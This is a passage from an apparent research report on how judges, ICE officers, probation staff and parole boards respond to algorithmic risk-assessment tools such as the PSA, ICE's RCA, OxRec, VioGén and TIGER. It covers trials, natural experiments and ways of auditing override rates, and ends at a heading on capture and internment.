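In the simplest version of their model, a judge ignores the tool until the share of cases with a score passes a certain level, and then always follows it. Suppose that level is 60 percent. A trial that shows scores in half the cases would find no effect, yet the judge would follow every recommendation once the county adopted the tool fully. The Dane County judge followed some recommendations and rejected many others, so this version does not describe him. But his responsiveness could still have risen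 gradually if he had seen scores in more cases.

Hanson described another way the trial may have understated the effect. As he became familiar with the PSA, he felt increasingly able to guess part of what it would have shown in odd-numbered cases. If those guesses influenced him, the tool affected his decisions in both groups, and comparing the groups would miss some of its influence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a printout in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. To make this more plausible, they counted only each person's first case, and they cite a check of the earlier data that was consistent with the assumption. Counting only first cases excludes those in which the judge might remember a defendant's earlier score, but he could still learn from other cases how the formula works or form a general habit of ignoring it.

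The trial could instead have overstated the effect of full adoption. Noti and Chen's volunteers tended to follow advice more when they saw it less often, and judges may do the same. To test this, researchers could vary the share of cases that receive the intervention, a design Raji and Liu point to. For example, some judges might see scores in a quarter of their cases and others in half or all of them. Such a trial would need many more judges than Dane County had.

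### One judge, one county and cash bail

Because one person made nearly all the decisions, the 1,891 cases are much better evidence about Hanson than about judges in general. He liked the tool and thought it used most of the facts he already considered important. That overlap may explain why the tool changed few of his decisions. Another judge might distrust the PSA and ignore it, or be too short of time to do more than follow its recommendation.

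The county was unusual too. It adopted the PSA as part of a wider effort to reduce jail time, and its officials were eager to find out what worked. Greiner and colleagues say their experience in other counties differed in many ways.

Cash bail is also an imperfect stand-in for detention. Imai and colleagues record a new crime for 110 of the 481 people on whom the judge set cash bail, so evidently many of them left jail. A judge might respond differently to a score if rejecting its advice meant certain detention or certain release.

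Another difficulty is that Wisconsin law lets judges set the amount of cash bail only to make sure that people return to court. Hanson therefore concentrated on the risk of missed court dates, but the main measure of his decisions in the 2025 paper is new crimes. The similar results for missed court dates in the earlier version reduce this concern but do not remove it.

Drawing conclusions about internment is even harder. Hanson could check a defendant's record himself, and he often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the printout. Defendants could also ask a judge to review their bail as often as every 72 hours. An internment review board may have no public records to consult and no defence lawyer to point out mistakes. The PSA is also a short formula whose inputs appear on the printout, and a board may find it much harder to resist a complex model built on secret intelligence.

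More evidence may come from the remaining 60 percent of the Dane County cases and from three trials that the Harvard lab has started in another state. Those trials assign the printout by person rather than by hearing, so someone arrested twice stays in the same group. A judge therefore can't see a defendant's score at one hearing and remember it at a later one where it is withheld. But if the same judges still handle cases with and without scores, Raji and Liu's objection will still apply.

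## What happened when agencies introduced or changed a tool

Raji and Liu's objection does not apply when an agency changes its tool for every case on the same day, because no official still decides some cases the old way. ICE and several American courts have made such changes, and researchers have studied them as natural experiments. All of these changes concerned civilian detention or sentencing, not capture or internment.

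### How a sudden change reveals an effect

Suppose an agency releases about 10 percent of the people it arrests each week in April and May, installs a new version of its tool on a Monday in June, and releases about 5 percent each week after that. The people it arrests on the Friday before are probably much like those it arrests on the Tuesday after, and the same officers handle both groups. A gradual trend, such as a slow rise in serious crime, could not halve the release rate over a weekend. Economists call this comparison of decisions just before and after a date a "regression discontinuity in time."

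Comparing decisions just before and just after a tool changes misleads if something else happened on the same day. An email ordering officers to detain more people would lower the release rate even if nobody looked at the tool. The comparison also measures the initial effect, which may fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent and non-financial bonds became 6.5 percent more common, but neither change lasted beyond two months.

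### How ICE's tool reached its advice

An ICE officer runs the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) when booking someone into custody. ICE's databases supply the person's criminal and immigration record, and the officer asks about family, housing and health. According to Evans and Koulish's reconstruction of the rules, the tool adds up points separately for danger and flight risk, converts each total into a low, medium or high level, and looks up the pair of levels in a grid.

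In the first version, the grid had four outcomes: release, detention with the option of paying a bond, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which gave no advice. The officer could disagree and say why. A supervisor then made the final decision, and had to write a justification only when departing from the recommendation. The supervisor could look up the individual facts behind the levels but did not have to.

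The tool recommended release only for people rated low on both scales, and a low flight-risk rating required several ties to the community, such as an American spouse, a settled address and a lawyer. In early 2013, soon after ICE introduced the tool nationwide, it recommended release for 0.8 percent of people, bond for 33 percent and detention without bond for 47 percent, and left the decision to the supervisor for 20 percent. Supervisors held 76 percent without bond, set a bond for 15 percent and released 10 percent. They overrode the tool in a quarter of cases, most often to refuse a bond it had recommended.

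The tool's points mixed policy with prediction from the start. In the scoring for detention recommendations, a charge of drunk driving earned seven points, as many as a charge of intentional homicide. When the tool was used to set a detainee's security level, drunk driving counted as a minor offence, as it did elsewhere in the scoring table. Evans and Koulish infer that the offence got extra weight in detention recommendations because it was an enforcement priority. A supervisor who saw only the word "medium" beside "public safety" could not have known about the extra weight.

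### Edits that moved the tool toward the officers

ICE treated overrides, which normally correct a tool's advice one case at a time, as a reason to change the tool. In January 2014 its headquarters told field offices that new scoring rules would reduce overrides by supervisors, because the recommendations would be closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions officers were already making. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that released people had committed more crimes than the tool predicted.

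Some of the edits were lenient, giving less weight to petty theft and more to family ties. But possession of most drugs now counted as a more serious offence, and ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3.

ICE revised the tool more extensively in February 2015 to match the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. The tool no longer counted a record of absconding, and it stopped recommending bond for anyone.

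The rules that Evans and Koulish published can be used to compare how these versions would treat one hypothetical man. He has a 2012 conviction for possessing cocaine, lives with his American wife at a settled address, and has a lawyer and valid identification. ICE wants to deport him for abusing his visa, not for the conviction, so his detention is not mandatory.

| Rules in force | Danger | Flight risk | Recommendation |
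|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Low (2 points) | Low | Release |
| 2014 | Medium (4 points) | Low | Supervisor to determine |
| From February 2015 | Medium (4 points) | Medium | Detain without bond |

The man did nothing new in those years, but his drug offence counted for two more points in 2014. In 2015 his visa violation counted for seven more, and his ties lost most of their value.

Edits like these also distort the agreement rate. If supervisors detain 100 people against the tool's advice, and ICE then rewrites the rules so that the tool recommends detention for all 100, agreement rises even though no decision has changed. Moving cases into "supervisor to determine" has a similar effect, because a supervisor cannot override advice that the tool never gave. In this period, officials influenced the tool at least as much as it influenced them. *Punishing with impunity*, a later study of the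 RCA, concludes that officers' heavy use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above. *The Human Factor* traces both the officers' use of the tool and ICE's edits to their working context, including the agents' political preferences.

Legal errors in the tool were harder for officers to correct than recommendations they disliked, because officers might not notice the errors. ICE had programmed the RCA to treat a conviction for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention. The statute makes that offence grounds for deportation but does not require detention. A supervisor would have had to know the statute better than the software's designers did to catch the mistake. Evans and Koulish think it may have led ICE to hold thousands of people without bond.

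### June 2017: the end of the release recommendation

Hausman compared decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017, the day ICE removed the release recommendation. The share of people ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 to around 5 percent.

On the same day, ICE also revised the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Hausman's estimate therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes made that day. Afterwards, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

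Removing recommendations to release had a large effect, even though officers had overridden them well over half the time, because officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Before the change, people got out mainly when the tool recommended release or gave no advice. The edit ended releases of the first kind and reduced those of the second. The table illustrates this with invented numbers chosen to fit Hausman's main results.

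| Tool's advice | People before | Released before | People after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 250 | 60 | 83 | 20 |
| Detain | 650 | 0 | 917 | 30 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **1,000** | **50** |

In this example, officers follow 100 percent of the recommendations to detain before the edit and about 97 percent after it, while the number of releases falls by half. An auditor who looked only at how often officers followed those recommendations might conclude that they had become slightly more independent.

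Hausman's real figures also give a rough lower limit for responsiveness. About 10 percent of people would have been released under the old settings, and about half of that group were not released under the new ones. Even if everyone in the group received the new advice to detain, officials must have followed it in about half of the cases where they would otherwise have released the person. The Dane County judge's responsiveness to advice to set cash bail was about 0.15. The comparison is rough because the ICE figure measures a change from one version of a tool to another and combines the choices of officers and supervisors.

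Supervisors strengthened the effect. After the change, officers chose release against the tool's advice slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The supervisor's review, which would normally look like an additional safeguard, pushed decisions back toward the tool's recommendation.

Evans and Koulish also cite a Reuters report that the detention of people with no criminal record tripled after the edit. This increase is weaker evidence of the tool's influence, since ICE may also have been arresting more people without records. Hausman's comparison of adjacent dates largely avoids this problem. But his data contain no demographic information, so he could not test whether the edit affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others.

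### A change of policy that nobody had to announce

ICE could instead have ordered officers in writing to release fewer people. Officers would have known they were carrying out a new policy, and lawyers could have challenged it. Hausman describes the edit as a policy decision that ICE put into effect through its software. The forms and the sequence of signatures stayed the same, and each file still recorded that an officer and a supervisor had considered the person's case.

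The people with the most reason to object to the 2017 edit would have had difficulty noticing it, because ICE does not give the RCA's results to the detainee, the detainee's lawyer or the immigration judge who reviews the detention. Even Evans and Koulish, who had sued for the scoring rules, cite a Reuters investigation published a year after the edit as their source for it.

A person's detention is lawful only if it serves to prevent flight or danger. An officer who signed for release before the edit and for detention after it, in two cases with the same facts, had learned nothing new about the risk that either person posed. A defender of ICE could reply that elected governments are entitled to set detention policy and that officers, unlike judges, are supposed to carry it out, so the edit displaced nobody because the officers never had a right to follow their own policy. That is a fair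 answer to a complaint about the officers' independence, but a poor answer to a detainee whose risk has not changed. Hausman concludes only that agencies should make such changes as openly as they make other policy changes.

### Kentucky: the same score with new advice

Because ICE changed scores and recommendations together, Hausman cannot tell which of them influenced the officers. The effect of Kentucky's change is easier to isolate. The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. From March 2011 it used a formula that put totals of 0 to 5 in a low band, 6 to 13 in a moderate band and 14 to 24 in a high one. Within a day of booking, a court employee telephoned a judge, described the case and might mention the band, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

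On 8 June 2011, House Bill 463 began recommending that judges not require money for release for defendants in the low or moderate band. The formula stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation with a few spoken words, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for the high band, which gave researchers a comparison group.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law took effect, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, where little changed. Dividing 15 by the 69 percent of defendants who had previously not been released without a money requirement gives a responsiveness of about 0.22, close to the 0.23 for release recommendations in Dane County.

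The law was about 150 pages long, and two of its other provisions could have produced part of the rise. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed who came before a judge. Albright excluded these offences from the data. The other required judges to consider the risk band, so some may have been hearing it for the first time.

To deal with the second problem, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between 13 and 14 points, whose predicted risks were almost identical. After the law, those just below the boundary were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". The recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2 points. A similar comparison at the boundary between low and moderate, where the recommendation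 was the same on both sides, suggested that judges had been using the bands in about 80 percent of cases before the law required it. Allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the boundary between moderate and high. Albright's March 2024 version put the increase at 50 percent.

The rise of 30 to 40 percent was from a low base, since only about 16 percent of people just above the line avoided money bail. Even with a gain of 6.2 points, most people just below the line still had to pay. Near the boundary, judges followed the new advice in only about 7 percent of the cases they would otherwise have decided differently.

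Judges still required money from more than half of the people for whom the law recommended release without it. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if Kentucky's judges had always followed the advice, but found that many ignored it. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the law as a whole and found a clear change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in release, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

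In 2013 Kentucky went further and openly replaced the judge's decision with a rule in some cases. Under a programme called Administrative Release, jails automatically released people arrested for certain misdemeanours if their scores were low, as Albright (2025) describes in a separate study. Jails could use the rule only to release people.

### Why advice matters when the prediction is old news

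If judges already know a defendant's risk band, advice based on that band tells them nothing new about the defendant. Albright explains its effect with a simple model of blame. A judge requires money when

*p* × *c* > *q* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again after a lenient decision, *c* is the blame the judge would then face, *q* is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *d* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone.

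Suppose *p* is 0.2, *c* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires money. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it, and *c* may fall to 6. The left side is then 1.2, and the judge releases the same defendant without changing the prediction.

One group of cases supports the idea that something other than information influenced judges' decisions. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, not even a missed court date. Judges could see that these people were low risk without being told their risk band, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

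The results fit Albright's explanation, but also others. Some judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have preferred not to give a reason for departing from them. Albright now describes the effect more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which allows for these motives.

### Are the overrides any good?

Kentucky's judges kept a great deal of independence, but whether this benefited defendants and the public depends on how the judges used it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) compared bail judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations in the same cases. It found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance.

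The selective labels problem makes such a comparison difficult. One way around it is to compare judges who receive similar cases but release different shares of them. If one judge releases 60 percent and another 80 percent, the second judge's records provide some evidence of how people the first would have detained behave when released. The method requires assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges detain, so its results are less direct than a count of errors.

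The finding weakens the idea that an override is a sign of careful judgement. The law in that setting requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't defend a poor prediction by saying they were weighing something else. But a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm, and a ban on overrides would prevent them from improving on it. The Dane County results were also less favourable to the tool.

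Sentencing is different because judges have other legitimate aims. Virginia adopted a statewide risk assessment for sentencing in 2002 to help judges identify people they could safely divert from prison. Jennifer Doleac and Megan Stevenson found that judges often showed leniency to young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk. Many of those overrides would count as mistakes if reoffending were the only measure, but a judge could accept the prediction and still decline to act on it because he thinks an 18-year-old is less blameworthy than a 40-year-old. The American Constitution Society's brief found little or no effect on incarceration in either state, which suggests that judges' discretion prevented much of the change the tools' supporters had hoped for.

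### Why did officers and judges respond so differently?

Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain. The table compares ICE with three groups of judges. The figures for Virginia and the second row come from Hausman's review of earlier research, and the figures for Dane County come from the counts in the trial.

| Setting | Overrode lenient advice | Overrode strict advice |
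|---|---|---|
| ICE, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| Bail judges in research Hausman cites | 12% | Over half |
| Dane County judge, with the printout | 11% | 48% |
| Virginia judges, sentencing | 57% | 27% |

Override rates depend heavily on where each agency set its threshold. Kentucky recommended leniency for 90 percent of defendants when judges had been granting it to 32 percent, so frequent overrides were almost inevitable. Albright calculated that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing practice. A low override rate can likewise mean that decision-makers already agree with the advice.

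ICE officers probably agreed with the tool's recommendations to detain partly because they already favored detention. In its first months, the tool did not recommend detention for most people with a serious illness, a disability or sole care of a child, unless the law required it. ICE still held 63 percent of the vulnerable people whom it was free to release. Officers who detained so readily without being advised to would agree with most recommendations to detain even if they ignored the tool. But their inclinations can't explain the drop in June 2017, because the officers would not all have become twice as strict over a weekend.

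Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may account for the pattern. An ICE officer answers to a supervisor who reviews each decision, but no superior has to approve a judge's bail order before it takes effect. The rise in overruled releases after the edit supports this explanation but does not prove it. The officers may have followed the new advice for the same reasons as their supervisors, or to avoid having to justify a different decision in writing, whereas a judge in Kentucky could set aside the advice by saying two words over the telephone.

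The evidence for fear of blame is better, though all of it concerns judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, those seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards their release decisions returned to normal. The judges and the tool stayed the same, so the change in public scrutiny is the most likely cause. Defendants' misconduct changed little. Angelova and colleagues, in a later version of their study that Albright cites, also found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

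The Dane County judge and the bail judges in the table's second row followed lenient advice more faithfully than strict advice. If fear of blame were the only influence, officials everywhere would do the reverse. Perhaps disregarding strict advice is riskier for ICE officers and judges without job security than for judges who have it. If so, independence and blame are partly the same explanation, because an official whom nobody can punish has less to fear from a bad release.

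Researchers have isolated the effect of the advice's wording better than that of any other factor. Albright held the formula constant and could separate most of the recommendation's effect from that of the risk band. At ICE, a recommendation to release may have protected officers from blame in the same way, and removing it would then have taken away that protection. But the scores, the referrals and the recommendation all changed on the same day, and Hausman could not measure any variation in officers' fear of blame.

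To separate hierarchy from the other explanations, researchers would need to study a change in which the same officers, using the same tool, decide some releases that a supervisor must approve and others that take effect on the officer's own signature. No one has yet studied such a change.

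## Records and audits: how often officials depart from the tool

Many agencies record what the tool advised and what the official then did. Few run a trial or change a tool abruptly, so these records are often the only evidence of how officials respond to the tool. The systems below are used in civilian prisons, policing, probation and immigration, not in capture or internment.

| System | What it estimates or proposes | Who decides | What a departure requires | Reported agreement |
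|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec, Netherlands | Reoffending within two years | A probation officer advises, a judge decides | Reasons | 78% |
| VioGén, Spain | Repeated violence against a woman | A police officer | Raising the rating by hand | About 95% |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Reoffending after prison | Justice professionals | They need not agree with it | "Great majority" |
| IPIC, United Kingdom | The next step in an immigration case | Home Office staff | An explanation | – |
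| Hurricane Score, United States | Absconding from supervision | An ICE officer | Nothing, as it makes no recommendation | Undefined |
| TIGER, Louisiana | Reoffending | A parole board, but only for low-risk prisoners | The law allows none | Fixed by law |

### Agreement with a faulty formula

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. Judges may consider this advice when imposing a prison sentence or releasing a prisoner early. Since 2018 the service has used OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend based on 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug use. It gives the risk as a percentage and labels it low, medium or high.

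Officers had to complete OxRec in every advisory case but could depart from its label if they gave reasons. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, they used the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Their final judgement matched the tool in 78 percent of cases, so they departed from it about 9,600 times a year. For three similar tools used on male sex offenders and suspects, the final judgement matched in 82 percent of cases.

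The inspectorate could not establish what officers would have concluded without OxRec. The agreement formula gives a responsiveness of about 0.27 if their own judgement would have matched the tool in 70 percent of cases, and 0.56 if it would have matched in half.

Other findings in the report suggest that OxRec had considerable influence. The software showed officers the OxRec result and then immediately asked for their final judgement. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectorate interviewed five officers and heard that OxRec counted as much as their own estimate and sometimes decided doubtful cases, though some insisted that they could depart from it.

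The inspectorate also found that OxRec had never worked as intended. The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and it gave drug problems too little weight. The service had also set the formula to treat everyone as free of serious mental illness. To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty and the intended versions. The label for general reoffending was too low in 14 percent of combinations and too high in 7 percent. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of wrong labels in actual cases may differ.

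These faults change what the 78 percent means. For example, OxRec should label a prisoner high-risk if his correct estimate is 52 percent, but the faulty version gives him 46 percent and labels him medium. An officer who rightly judges him high-risk is then recorded as departing from the tool, and one who copies the label is recorded as agreeing with it.

Officers departed from the tool thousands of times a year and had to give reasons, but this did not lead the service to find the errors. Sorting the departures by group might have helped. If officers regularly raised the rating for prisoners and lowered it for everyone else, that pattern would have suggested that the formulas were swapped.

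The errors also allow a better test of the officers. If officers departed equally often from right and wrong labels, they endorsed a wrong one in roughly 16 percent of cases, or about 7,000 a year. If they departed mostly from wrong labels, they were using information that the formula did not include. The service has collected data since 2018, so it could recalculate the old scores and compare how often officers departed from right and wrong labels.

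The effects may have reached the courts, because the software automatically copied the OxRec percentage into the officer's report. A judge who reads a high score and then an officer's opinion that the risk is high may treat them as independent assessments, even if the officer based that opinion on the score. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, but did not examine how much OxRec had influenced the advice or the sentences.

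The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's reply to the inspectorate, says officers still assess risk, and a colleague checks their assessments in place of the tool. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, and the ministry expected to update parliament in the autumn. The three tools for sex offences remained in use.

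The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody can now determine whether officers would have given different advice. That is true of any individual case, but the pause allows researchers to compare officers' average ratings of similar people in the weeks before and after 12 February, as Hausman did for ICE. Any difference would reflect the combined effect of losing the tool and adding checks by colleagues.

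### Overrides that go only one way

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence to a woman who has reported a partner or former partner for violence. An officer then chooses protective measures for that level of risk, from discreet occasional checks to an alarm button. If the rating is too low, the victim gets too little protection. In a detention case, by contrast, a harmless person may stay locked up because a rating is too high.

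Officers can raise the automatic rating if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Spanish officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, in an investigation that appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police practice barely changed in ten years or people are still repeating the old figure.

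In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the auditing organisation Eticas concludes from the 95 percent figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. The figure alone cannot support that conclusion. If officers can only raise a rating, the 95 percent includes those who agreed with it, those who thought it too high but could not lower it, and those who thought it too low but left it unchanged. Only the last group clearly deferred to the tool against their own judgement.

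The deaths are also hard to interpret. At least 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Low ratings can therefore be disastrously wrong, but these figures don't prove that the ratings are useless. If 80 percent of all assessed women had those ratings, for example, the women with higher ratings would still have been about three times as likely to be killed. Protection may also have saved some of the women with high ratings, which would make the tool look less accurate than it was.

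To judge the officers, an auditor would need to know what they wrote in the 55 files. An officer who recorded threats with a knife and kept a low rating made a different mistake from one who had no sign of danger. But the ministry has rarely given academics access to VioGén's data, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, and Eticas had to reconstruct the system from outside after the ministry did not accept its offer of a free internal audit.

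### When rejecting advice takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what its staff should do next. The campaign group Privacy International found that staff training materials refer to recommendations on deportation and immigration bail conditions. Its complaint to the data regulator also covers recommendations on detention, according to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* (2025).

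Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. If each explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 of 60 recommendations in a day spends an hour on explanations, while a colleague who accepts all 60 spends no time on them.

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. Even without targets, a high acceptance rate could result from the extra work of explaining a rejection. Requiring explanations may discourage careless or prejudiced rejections and reveal which of the tool's rules need changing, but the same argument applies to acceptances. If only rejections come with reasons, an auditor can study why officials disagreed with the tool but not why they agreed.

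The acceptance rate would also cover only the cases that IPIC put forward. Its rules select and rank cases, so the figures would not include anyone the rules had wrongly left out.

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) challenges IPIC and a second tool used to review electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the complaint could lead to a ban on the unlawful use of such tools, and that Privacy International had earlier complained successfully about GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

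### A score without a recommendation

Since February 2019, ICE has used its Hurricane Score to rate, from 1 to 5, the risk that people it supervises outside detention will abscond. The inputs include a person's violations, their time in the programme and whether they have a travel document, according to a DHS letter described by Fortune (2024).

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Hurricane Score* (2025), an entry in its AI inventory, explains that officers "may then consider" the score when they decide whether to change someone's supervision. The score does not come with a recommended level of supervision, so an officer has nothing to override. One officer might put everyone with a 5 under the strictest monitoring and everyone with a 1 under the lightest, while another ignores the score. The agency could not calculate an agreement rate for either officer without first deciding which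 level of supervision matches each score.

An auditor could still detect the score's influence by checking whether people just above the boundary between 3 and 4 receive stricter supervision than otherwise similar people just below it. Albright used this method on Kentucky's risk bands.

DHS acknowledges in the entry that a wrong score could lead to the wrong supervision if officers relied on it as a primary factor. DHS says the safeguard is that officers treat the score as one factor among many, but such an audit would have to establish that they do. Individual complaints are unlikely to provide that evidence because, according to the entry, people cannot appeal.

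The entry reports testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and a review by the department's chief AI officer. However, according to an essay in Lawfare, the department's inspector general found too little evidence that its AI systems meet such requirements. That criticism concerns the department's systems in general, so it does not establish that the Hurricane Score went untested.

### Three reasons for a low override rate

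Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend after release. Justice professionals make the final parole decision and do not have to accept the estimate. However, AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the professionals' evaluations seem to match the estimate in the great majority of cases.

A good tool could produce this pattern, because competent staff would seldom have reason to disagree with it. There is conflicting evidence on how good RisCanvi is. The Catalan justice department told Ara that the tool is right 75 to 80 percent of the time, and that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found its predictive ability robust. Eticas based its own audit, *Automating (In)Justice*, on interviews and public data, and concluded that RisCanvi is neither reliable nor fair enough.

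Even a tool that is right 80 percent of the time can be unimpressive. If 80 percent of released prisoners stay out of trouble, rating everyone as low risk would be just as accurate. The situation is more worrying in Spanish prisons outside Catalonia, where Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) calculates that the tool is right in 53 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the level of risk. Staff who almost never departed from that tool would be accepting many wrong estimates.

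Officials also override a tool less often when they and the tool rely on the same wrong information. If a prisoner's file wrongly records an escape attempt, a prison officer and a formula that both use the file will both rate the prisoner as dangerous. The officer may then honestly believe that the tool has confirmed an independent judgement.

The remaining explanation is deference. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. But many people who work with RisCanvi do not trust it, according to the Eticas audit as reported by Euronews (2024). Those who defer may therefore do so because it is easier or safer, not because they believe the score. The audit also reports that RisCanvi fails to make outcomes uniform and reduce discretion, though it should have done both if staff were copying the score.

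An agency can tell these explanations apart by checking the underlying facts and having officials record their own view before they see the score. If it has only the finished records, it can still learn a good deal by breaking them down into categories.

### Direction, official, time and outcome

The table compares two hypothetical parole boards that each decide 1,000 cases. For each board, the tool recommends release for 400 prisoners and continued detention for 600, and the board overrides it 50 times.

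| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Recommendations to release that the board rejected | 45 of 400 (11%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |
| Recommendations to detain that the board rejected | 5 of 600 (0.8%) | 40 of 600 (6.7%) |
| Prisoners released | 360 | 430 |

Board A uses its discretion mostly to keep people in prison, while Board B uses it mostly to release them. Their overall override rates do not show the resulting difference of 70 releases. The 78 percent figure for OxRec also does not separate officers who raised the risk rating from those who lowered it.

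The direction of a departure also determines what an auditor can learn from later outcomes. Board B released 40 people against the tool's recommendation, so an auditor can find out how many reoffended. If the tool gave them an average risk of 45 percent but only 8 of the 40 reoffended, the board probably noticed something that the tool's estimates left out. If 18 reoffended, the board did no better than those estimates. An auditor can't check Board A's 45 refusals this way because of the selective labels problem: those prisoners stayed inside.

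The agency should then compare individual officials. A 5 percent override rate could come from an office where ten officers each reject about one recommendation in 20, or from one where nine accept everything and the tenth rejects half. In the second office, a detainee's chance of an independent decision depends on which officer gets the file. A short run of agreement means little, but an officer who shared colleagues' 5 percent rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of deciding 100 similar cases without an override. A run that long is a good reason to read some of the officer's files.

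Computer logs may show how long each decision took, but comparing the times for overrides and agreements is misleading. Overrides take longer if the officer has to write an explanation, and difficult cases need more time whatever the officer decides. It is more useful to compare how often the same officer overrides the tool on quiet and busy days. If the rate is 12 percent on days with 20 files but 3 percent on days with 60, and the files are otherwise similar, lack of time is a likely cause of the difference.

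### When the law forbids the override

Louisiana abolished parole in 2024 for nearly everyone imprisoned for crimes committed after 1 August of that year. Under another law, most people already in prison can seek parole only if they are low risk according to a score called TIGER, ProPublica reported with Verite News. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole consideration, according to the version published by WWNO (2025).

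In 2021 LSU, which developed the score, described how a low rating had helped a man leave Angola prison after 44 years. A low rating is now required even to get a hearing.

The statute bars the board from releasing a prisoner rated moderate or high risk, so its perfect agreement with TIGER in these cases is not evidence of automation bias. Members can still refuse parole to someone with a low score, which means their remaining discretion can only keep people in prison. Kentucky's Administrative Release programme also replaced a human decision with a rule, but that rule could only release people.

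Denying parole because of a TIGER rating differs from denying it because of a conviction, since the rating is a forecast that may be wrong about the prisoner and the conviction is for something he has done. One prisoner told ProPublica that he had no idea how the scores worked and that nothing he did could change his. A board that heard his case could at least consider evidence that the forecast was mistaken. A supporter of the law could still reasonably defend the legislature's authority, because legislatures have always set conditions for parole and a rule excluding everyone convicted of a certain crime also leaves the board no discretion.

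ProPublica later reported that parole hearings had fallen to their lowest level in at least a decade. TIGER does not account for the whole decline, because the number of eligible prisoners had been falling since 2020, after a temporary surge that followed a 2017 reform. The board's decisions would be an even weaker measure of the score's effect. If the board held hearings for 100 low-risk prisoners and released 60, its recorded release rate would be 60 percent whether TIGER had kept 40 other prisoners from a hearing or 4,000.

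## Capture and internment: reports on biometric matching, target lists and threat scores

Louisiana's TIGER score determines which prisoners a parole board meets. Tools used at capture have a similar effect earlier, because they influence whom soldiers or officers seize, and a review board meets only people already in custody.

The evidence on capture is weaker than the evidence from courts. It comes from press investigations, leaked documents, testimony and lawyers' summaries, and includes no randomised trials or override records. The most detailed evidence concerns American immigration arrests, which are civilian.

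### Minutes to decide, and review only afterwards

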